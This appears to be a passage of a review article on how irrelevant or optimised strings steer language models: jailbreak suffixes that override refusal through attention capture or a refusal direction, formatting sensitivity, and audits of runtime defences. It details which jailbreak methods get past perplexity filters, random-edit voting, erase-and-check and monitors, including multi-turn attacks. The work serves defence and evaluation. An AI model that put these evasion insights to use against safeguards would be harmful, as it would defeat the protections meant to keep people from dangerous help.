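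The researchers sorted the heads by how they responded to attacks, so it is not surprising that attacks suppressed one group and boosted another. An intervention gives firmer evidence, because changing just eight of the suppressed heads raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 0% to more than 95%. A suffix therefore doesn't have to remove every trace of the harm from the model's activations.

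Tracing the drop in the early heads to particular tokens also showed that the attack text made a negative contribution. Crowding out alone would only shrink the request's positive contribution, so this is evidence that the attack text's content matters too. The active heads in the middle layers are harder to interpret because they responded even more strongly to the attack text than to the request. Some of the remaining signal may therefore come from the attack text rather than the request.

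In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised strings to go before the request instead of after it. On Llama 2, these prefixes worked on 35% of harmful requests, compared with 40% for suffixes. Even when a prefix succeeded, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, although some early layers attended more to the prefix. The researchers conclude that attention in the later layers does not fully show how such attacks work.

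This is a problem for any account in which a string must take most of the attention in the later layers. It is weaker evidence against attention capture as Ben-Tov and colleagues define it, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights, not contributions, and measured them from the response tokens rather than the template tokens before them. A string at the start can also change the activations of every request token after it, so the template tokens could attend to the request and still receive information that the string had altered.

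*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) also found a mixed pattern, in which the most important components attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at the same time. It interprets this as a conflict between being safe and following instructions. That interpretation fits a contest between contributions better than the complete removal of one. But the evidence comes from attention patterns, and a component can attend to the request without using much of its content.

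Length alone can also affect refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that long stretches of harmless text weakened the refusal signal in open reasoning models.

These results suggest that both mechanisms contribute. Optimised suffixes capture an unusual amount of the template tokens' attention, and attack text can also directly counteract refusal. An experiment that none of these studies ran could measure how much each mechanism contributes. An attention head uses a token's key to decide how much weight the token gets, and its value to determine what the token contributes. A researcher could therefore keep the keys of an effective suffix but replace its values with those of a random string. If the model still complied, crowding out would be enough to override refusal, whereas if it refused again, the suffix's content would be necessary too.

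### From small open models to current systems

The evidence for a refusal direction covers a wider range of models than the evidence for attention capture. Arditi and colleagues found the direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues found one in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. Removing the direction from Qwen3-14B raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues made most of their measurements of attention capture on one model with two billion parameters and checked some of them on two others, the larger with eight billion.

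Even among small models, the effect of a particular string varies greatly. Eddoubi and colleagues tested strings made for one model on four others. Strings made for other models never worked on Llama 2 when kept in their original position, but they worked on 15–54% of requests to Vicuna, which has weaker safety training. Many models could still share a mechanism even if they don't share the strings that trigger it.

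Outside researchers cannot repeat the blocking and patching tests on the leading commercial models of 2026, because the tests require access to the activations. Published robustness results also reflect safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that block risky exchanges and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This result covers the most serious failures of the whole system and does not measure how often optimised suffixes succeed. A classifier could also stop an attack that had already overridden the model's own refusal.

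Reasoning models may also differ in where refusal is determined. In Gemma2-2B, the response begins right after the template tokens, so a suffix that dominates these tokens can prevent a refusal before the response starts. A reasoning model first generates a long passage of reasoning, and each new token can attend to the original request again. This could give the model more chances to refuse despite the suffix, or more text in which the refusal signal can fade. To find out, a developer could measure the suffix's dominance at the template tokens and throughout the reasoning, with the external classifiers switched off.

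## Why most irrelevant strings do little and a few do much

Optimised suffixes captured attention in Gemma2-2B, while random strings of the same length did not. A person would call both kinds of string irrelevant, so the claim that irrelevant tokens have no effect is ambiguous. It could mean that a typical irrelevant string has practically no effect, or that no irrelevant string has any. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

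### One string in a million

Suppose that one random string in a million changes a model's response to some request. A researcher who tries 1,000 random strings has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that works (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000), while a researcher who tries ten million has a 99.995% chance. Even if both run their experiments correctly, the first would conclude that random strings do nothing and the second that they can override the model's usual response.

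If a thousand random strings all fail to change a model's behaviour, that limits how common effective strings can be. If three in a thousand worked, a run of 1,000 failures would happen only 5% of the time. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, so even if only one in a million worked, there would be 10^88 effective strings. Failed random trials therefore cannot show that a deliberate search would fail. A string that took ten million trials to find is also little evidence of how the model responds to the text that ordinary users type.

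Real searches can find effective strings faster than random sampling because they use information about partial success. Suppose each of 20 tokens is equally likely to push the response towards a change or away from it, and the response changes only if all 20 push towards it. About one random string in a million (2^20) would work, but a searcher who could measure each token's push separately would need only about 40 measurements to build one. Real tokens interact, so real searches take longer than in this example.

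Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of estimating how often three small transformers produce rare outputs. To measure the true probabilities, they ran more than four billion random strings of each of eight kinds, such as English words or pieces of Python code, through each model. They then chose next tokens that the model ranked first for between one string in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. For an output with a probability of one in ten million, that many random strings would contain an example only 0.65% of the time. Methods that searched for strings favouring the output, and then corrected for the bias this introduced, gave much more useful estimates than random sampling.

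*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that guided search can also fail. For the rarest outputs, it often finds no string and returns an estimate of zero, even though the true probability is above zero. The paper's alternative method works on activations instead of strings and splits a rare event into more common steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. This method avoids many false zeros but depends on an assumption about how activations are distributed.

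Only an exhaustive search can settle a claim about all strings, and it is feasible only in tiny cases. Wenliang and colleagues could try all 65,534 possible prompts because each was a sequence of at most 15 coin flips. Sampling prompts from the task itself would usually miss the best one, an unbroken run of heads, because a coin that lands heads 70% of the time produces ten heads in a row only 2.8% of the time.

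Rare strings also matter when nobody is searching for them. If a model answers a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about a thousand times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures from a small test set by extrapolating from the prompts most likely to produce the behaviour.

### The decision margin

Whether a string changes an answer also depends on the decision margin, the gap between the model's two highest next-token scores. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

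Suppose an irrelevant string shifts this gap by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer flips if the shift goes against the leading choice and exceeds the margin, which happens with probability Φ(−margin/0.5). The table assumes that only two choices have any real chance.

| Margin | Probabilities of the two choices | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
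| 0.2 | 55% and 45% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 62% and 38% | 16% |
| 1 | 73% and 27% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 88% and 12% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 | 95% and 5% | 1 in a billion |

If a test has ten questions with a margin of 0.2 and 90 with a margin of 2, the string changes 3.4 answers on average, nearly all of them among the ten close questions. On some of those, the model slightly favoured a wrong answer, so a few of the changes are improvements. This would produce the results of the experiments with nonsense passages, in which individual answers changed but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

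A string can also shift the model's answers to every question in the same direction. If the average shift is 1 against the leading choice and the standard deviation is unchanged, about 95% of answers with a margin of 0.2 flip, as do half of those with a margin of 1 and 2.3% of those with a margin of 2. Accuracy then falls sharply if the leading choice is usually right.

The last rows of the table should not be taken literally. Wu and Hilton included a method that treats the margin as normally distributed, but only as a simple baseline. Parulekar and Liu point out that activations in language models have heavy tails, so extreme values are more common than a normal curve predicts. Large shifts may therefore be rare but still more common than one in a billion.

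### Formatting

Spacing, punctuation and capital letters can shift the margin without changing a question's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested models of that time on 53 classification tasks, each in ten equivalent formats. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In one task with four possible answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the colons must have pushed most answers towards the same wrong choices.

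The spread is a worst-case measure, so it grows with the number of formats tried. If a model's accuracy across formats were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread would be about 6 points among ten formats and almost 12 among 320. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing twenty formats instead of ten would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. Typical changes had much smaller effects. When the researchers made one small change to a format and compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, accuracy moved by 5 points or more in 11% of cases.

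Later models were still sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between a prompt's worked examples and changed nothing else. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, on two multiple-choice tests.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
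| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7–52.0 | 41.9–47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5–65.0 | 47.0–48.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8–60.2 | 59.2–69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2–80.2 | 67.2–69.8 |

GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33.0% to 78.6% depending on the separator, the widest gap of all. But most separators had fairly little effect. The average score was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark, which produced the lowest score, accounted for more than half of the variance.

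A separator is not quite as irrelevant as a row of dots, because it helps show where one example ends. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 29.9% to 57.8%. In a list-lookup task, using a line break instead of a space raised the measured attention to the right entry by 25%. Some separators may therefore make the prompt's structure harder for the model to detect.

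### Is it the answer or the scoring?

The same models' scores varied much less on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU. A difference in difficulty does not explain this for Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 44.2% on ARC-Challenge and 39.8% on MMLU. Another possible explanation is that the scoring software sometimes fails to recognise a correct answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that crude scoring rules explain much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 differently worded templates. Standard scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for an answer in a fixed form. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a language model judged whether each response meant the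 same as the correct answer. On a mathematics test, a rule-based check was about as stable as the judge because it recognised equivalent expressions.

The earlier formatting results also fit this objection. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when they scored answers by strictly matching the response's opening words. This was more than double the share under the other scoring method.

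Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of three tests, with each question asked in all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions. On GPQA, a much harder science test, this was true of only 52%, so 24 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong at least once. The researchers nevertheless take the agreement as evidence that templates hardly matter. A small effect per template is enough to change that many GPQA results. If every question had an independent 5.3% chance of departing from its usual result in each template, 48% would do so at least once in 12. More changes on the harder test are also expected if harder questions tend to have smaller decision margins.

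Irrelevant characters can affect a model by changing how text is split into tokens, even when recognising answers plays no part. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added spaces, tabs or line breaks to the end of 164 programming problems, and the share that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model solved ranged from 0% to 34.15%. The added characters can change the tokens where the prompt meets the response, producing a sequence that was rare in training. Token boundaries also affect scoring. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.47% on MMLU when the space before the answer letter was a separate token, and 63.93% when the space and letter formed one token.

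### Why single tokens usually change little

The sensitivity of an input is the number of positions where changing one token would change the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers tend towards functions with low sensitivity, more so than an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. This may explain why most small changes have no effect.

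Parity and majority, two functions of a row of zeros and ones, differ in how sensitive they are to a change in one digit. Parity is whether the number of ones is even, so changing any digit changes the result. Majority is whichever digit appears more often. In a row of 101 digits, changing one can alter the majority only if the split is 51 to 50, which happens in about 16% of random rows. Transformers learn majority well but struggle with parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved one reason for this in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* When a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its parameters make the function much less sensitive. Training has difficulty finding such isolated parameter settings.

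*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) connects sensitivity to the margin. In the paper, a model has made a decision only if its output score is above ξ or below −ξ, so reversing a decision takes a shift of at least 2ξ. If the transformer's normalisation step includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, changing one of *N* tokens shifts the score by at most *C*/*N*. Once *N* exceeds *C*/(2ξ), no single change can reverse a decision. But *C* can be enormous, for much the same reason that a sharp attention head can keep its focus in a very long prompt, so the bound may not be useful for prompts of ordinary length.

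They also studied transformers without this constant. They proved that, for random parameters and long enough inputs, at least *N*^((*D*−1)/(2*L*) − 5) inputs almost surely have zero sensitivity, where *D* is the number of activations per token and *L* the number of layers. With *D* = 4,096 and *L* = 32, this is about *N*^59. If the theorem already applied at *N* = 1,000, it would guarantee about 10^177 such inputs out of 10^301, which is too small a fraction for the theorem alone to establish that typical inputs are insensitive. The experiments of Kövér and colleagues are better evidence for that, because the sensitivities of their randomly initialised transformers clustered near zero and the bias remained after training.

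The theory covers only yes-or-no functions, and it deals with replacing tokens rather than adding them to a prompt, but measurements on language models are consistent with it. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) estimated the influence of each token in 256-token sequences for GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only about 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence, and the first and last positions had the most. No token had exactly zero influence, which is consistent with the proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different outputs. An optimised suffix sits near the end of the prompt, so its effect may come from its position as well as its tokens.

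A model with a bias towards low sensitivity can still be very sensitive on rare inputs, so some strings can have large effects. In the election with 101 voters, most outcomes have a sensitivity of zero, but at 51 to 50 any of the 51 winning votes could reverse the result. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that the bias can also lead transformers to miss the true function when they learn from noisy inputs.

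Refusals can also be close decisions. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that random edits to harmful requests measurably weakened refusal in nearly all the models it tested. Some of the effect may come from the extra tries. In this comparison, the models always produced the most probable next token, so an unedited request would yield essentially one response, while its edited versions could yield many. Random edits can also disrupt an optimised suffix, and some defences rely on this.

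### A test for inert and steering strings

The following procedure classes one string for one model, task and position.

1. Choose the model version, the requests, the position and the largest share of changed answers that counts as negligible, such as 1%. If a search produced the string, use requests that played no part in the search.
2. Run every request alone, with the string, and with 99 random strings of the same length in the same place. Where the model's probabilities are available, record the margin each time. Otherwise, sample each condition repeatedly.
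3. Judge the responses by their meaning, and have people check a sample of the judgements.
4. Calculate both the average change with its sign and the average size of the change without it, and correct the second for chance variation between runs.
5. Call the string inert if the whole 95% confidence interval for the share of changed answers lies below the limit, and steering if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, leave the string unclassified and test more requests.

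The number of requests matters most when the conclusion is that a string has no effect. If no answers change in 100 requests, the true share of changed answers could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests with no changes.

The fourth step follows the design of *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which matches responses to two prompts and separates the size of the difference from its direction. Sclar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, to check differences between models. If a string turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 0.002. If the string changes 20 answers each way, the test detects no difference, although 40 answers have changed. The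 string is still steering the model if repeated runs without it produce far fewer changes.

If the tested string has a larger effect than all 99 random ones, its particular tokens probably matter, since a string drawn the same way would rank first only once in 100 tests. The margins also indicate how strong the string is. A string that changes only answers with margins below 0.5 affects only close decisions, while one that regularly overturns margins of 3 does something random text almost never does.

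A researcher who wants to make a claim about a kind of string, such as rows of punctuation, would have to test many examples and report the share that change the model's behaviour. They would also have to repeat the test for each new model, because Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that worked well with one model often did not work well with another.

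## Jailbreak defences applied while the model runs

A developer cannot test every incoming string on hundreds of requests before replying to a user. Defences applied while the model runs therefore rely on assumptions about what steering strings look like or what they do. The table lists the main defences.

| Defence | What the system does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Flags prompts that contain improbable text | Steering strings look unlike ordinary writing |
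| Random edits or paraphrase | Alters the prompt, often several times, and may take a vote | Small changes break a steering string |
| Erase-and-check | Deletes parts of the prompt and checks the rest | The harmful request is recognisable without the added string |
| Suppression of attention capture | Weakens the strongest influences on the template tokens | Steering strings work by dominating those tokens |
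| Output classifier | Stops responses with harmful content | Harmful content is recognisable in the response |

Researchers developed many of these defences in 2023 and 2024, mainly against unreadable suffixes from the search method GCG.

### Filters for improbable text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

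If a request has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. If 20 gibberish tokens follow, each with a probability of 1/50,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is √(20 × 50,000), or 1,000. If the request had 60 such tokens, the same gibberish would raise the perplexity only to about 141. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

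Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts with GCG strings, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were typical of very short prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), a single typing error, doubling the last letter of "This film is good", raises the sentence's perplexity from 137 to 1,045. Prompts in rare languages would probably also trigger many false alarms, because a model predicts text poorly if its training data contained little of that kind.

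Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, because the attacks were long and the harmless prompts with high perplexity were mostly short. It caught 355 of 359 optimised strings in the test set but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a windowed perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). It caught every GCG string but also flagged an average of about 9% of ordinary instructions, with rates from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, such a filter would catch all 100 attacks in a million prompts and wrongly flag about 90,000 harmless ones. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

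*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar results from Google's tests of attacks hidden in material that its Gemini models read. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones.

Attackers who know about a filter can also adapt to it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that search methods could not easily produce strings that both passed the filter and overrode refusal. That difficulty no longer offers much protection. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that newer optimised suffixes read fluently and can match the perplexity of ordinary prompts. The paper's detector looks for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token, so a single odd word should not trigger it.

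### Random edits, paraphrase and voting

An optimised suffix often stops working if a few of its characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) use this fragility in their defence, *SmoothLLM*. They found that changing 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes lowered the suffixes' success rate below 1% for two of the three kinds of random edit they tried.

1. Make several copies of the prompt, for example ten.
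2. Change a fixed share of the characters in each copy at random. The edits cover the whole prompt, because the system does not know whether it contains a suffix or where one would begin.
3. Have the model respond to every copy, and have a judge label each response as harmful or safe.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen response from the winning side.

If each edited copy has an 80% chance of producing a safe response, at least five of ten responses will be safe 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 30%, this happens 15% of the time. Voting therefore makes the more common outcome even more likely. It also requires ten responses instead of one, and the edits slightly lower the quality of answers to harmless prompts.

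Robey and colleagues calculated a guaranteed success rate for the defence by assuming that a suffix always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two older open models and found that the attack's success rate declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 gives an attack success rate of 4.4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assumed instead that a suffix with at least *k* changes still succeeds with a probability of at most ε.

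In their example, a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time. With ε at 5%, each copy then has at least a 93% chance of being safe, and a vote among ten copies is almost certain to give a safe result. However, the 5% comes from success rates averaged over many attacks. If a few strings survive nearly every set of changes while the rest almost never do, voting gives no protection against those few, and an attacker needs only one of them. The calculation also assumes that attackers do not adapt their strings to the changes.

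Another way to disrupt a suffix is to have a language model paraphrase the prompt. Jain and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three older models complied with.

| Model | Plain request | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca 7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

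Paraphrasing removed most of the suffix's effect, but it could not make a model refuse requests that it would have accepted without the suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came partly from the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of responses to ordinary instructions by 10–15%. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can get around this defence, though doing so is probably much harder without that access.

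*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combined paraphrase with voting. It replaced SmoothLLM's character edits with rewrites that keep the meaning, because those edits improve robustness but reduce normal performance too much.

### Deleting text and checking the rest

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Its guarantee does not depend on how a suffix works. The system deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. A safety filter, a separate model that labels text as harmful or safe, checks the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

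Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request and an attacker appends 15 tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it whatever the 15 tokens were. This holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works. The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than the limit or requests that the filter misses without a suffix. It also does not limit how many harmless prompts the filter flags by mistake.

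The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. This was 92% when Llama 2 acted as the filter and 100% for a smaller classifier trained for the task. The 100% figure is based on only 120 requests from the same collection as the classifier's training data, so accuracy on other requests could be lower.

The number of checks the filter needs depends on where the added text might be. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, it needs 21 checks, however long the prompt is. If the added block could be anywhere, a 100-token prompt has 1,810 possible deletions of up to 20 tokens. If the added tokens could be scattered, deleting up to six of the 100 tokens gives about 1.3 billion versions. In the paper's tests, the smaller classifier took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens.

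Additional checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 suffix tokens, the system passed 97% of harmless prompts. Its accuracy dropped faster when it tried deletions throughout the prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes, but without a guarantee.

### Suppressing attention capture

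Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding that optimised suffixes dominate the template tokens to design a defence that needs no extra training. Each token of the user's message contributes to the template tokens through every attention head. The defence shrinks the 1% of these contributions with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. It does this for every prompt, so it does not have to detect whether there is a suffix.

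The table shows the results in percent. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The defence more than halved attack success in all three models and lowered scores on the other tests by about 0.6 to 2.2 points. This is also causal evidence that the strongest contributions matter to the attack. But the researchers tested only GCG suffixes and did not test attackers who knew about the defence. In the same study, forceful demands for cooperation dominated the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes did, so the defence would probably be less effective against them. The defence also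 requires control over the model's internal calculations, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually do not.

### Fluent prompts and the 2026 audit

A jailbreak can also be a fluent role-play or an invented scenario. Such a prompt isn't improbable, changing a few letters doesn't alter its meaning, and it may contain no separate string to delete. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026) tested how older defences cope with prompts like this. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what would happen if fluent prompts violated it.

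The audit ran 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the responses, and three people checked a sample of its labels. Across all conditions, the audit produced 13,800 records. The table shows the attack success rate for single prompts, in percent. In the masking defence, the model fills in randomly hidden words before the vote.

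| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Masking | Paraphrase and vote | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
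| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

No defence lowered the average by more than 2.7 points. The perplexity score never crossed any of the five thresholds in 3,000 checks, and all 346 successful jailbreaks passed. With erase-and-check, the success rate was the same whether the system deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, up to about 200 tokens. This is consistent with the guarantee of Kumar and colleagues, which applies only if some deletion leaves a plain harmful request. A role-play can spread the request over the whole text.

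The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. Erase-and-check and perplexity filters are designed only to block prompts, so they should not make a model comply more often. But DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma 4's from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. These increases probably reflect variation between runs, errors by the judge or how the researchers applied the defences. Other changes of this size may have the same causes. The clearest improvement, Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with masking, is too large to be due to chance in sampling 100 prompts, but Phi-4's rate rose by 12 points under the same defence.

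Pratap and colleagues stress that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for making so many. Their explanation is still plausible. Random edits preserve the meaning of a role-play but make its wording less like the text on which the model learned to refuse. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023, when splitting words into unusual tokens raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* also found that random edits weakened refusal. An edit that disrupts an optimised suffix can therefore make a request without such a suffix more likely to succeed.

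Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show a benefit. The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of defence. The audit did not include optimised suffixes, so it does not show how well the old defences still stop them in current models. The defences performed poorly even though the attackers used ordinary public prompts and did not adapt them to the defences.

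The audit also tested a monitor that scores a conversation after every message against attacks that spread a harmful request over four messages. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, including 75.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every attack made in a single message. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms did not predict which attacks would succeed. Without a comparison with the monitor off, the figures do not show whether it prevented any attacks.

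### Classifiers that read the response

An output classifier checks the model's response, so it can work without anyone knowing which input tokens steer the model. It can flag instructions for making a weapon whether they resulted from an unreadable suffix, a role-play or chance variation in sampling. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), Llama Guard 3 blocked 52–56% of responses for each of three kinds of suffix.

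*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic. Developers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, and language models use the rules to generate examples for training an output classifier. After every token, this classifier estimates whether the full response will be harmful, and it stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. Another classifier checks the prompt. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute.

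An output classifier can miss harmful content if the response makes sense only together with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had the classifier read both. To save computing, they first screened every exchange with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations the main model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This takes 3.5% of the computing that the earlier pair of classifiers needed. The probe's success fits the finding by Yin and colleagues that some signals of harm stay active inside a model even when an attack has overridden refusal.

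The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic in December 2025. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged a much larger share of ordinary instructions, 9%, but the two tests used different prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the participants found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. No attack worked on all eight. The participants could change their approach whenever the defence stopped them, so this result is stronger evidence than one from a fixed set of prompts.

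It is weaker evidence that the new system is more robust than its predecessors. An earlier two-stage version had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is 1.7, and the chance of finding at most one is 48%. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found jailbreaks that worked against the two-stage version on all the questions.

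In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, its testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. These figures cover each company's whole set of safeguards, so they do not show how much the classifiers contributed.

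Classifiers protect only against the kinds of harm their developers have defined, and people who run open models on their own computers have to add their own classifiers. Classifiers also do not help with most other effects of irrelevant text. If a stray sentence makes a model get an arithmetic problem wrong, the response contains nothing harmful for a classifier to detect.

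## Training models to ignore irrelevant text

Developers use consistency training to teach a model to respond as though text that should not affect its response were absent. Unlike filters, random edits and output classifiers, this method changes the model itself.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this goal as an invariance. If *f* is the model, *x* a prompt and *g* a change that should make no difference, such as adding the user's guess at the answer, then for every prompt

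*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Developers don't need to know the right answer to check whether irrelevant text changes a model's response. They only have to compare its responses with and without that text. But a model that answers "B" to every question would pass this check, so training needs a second goal, such as accuracy.

### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

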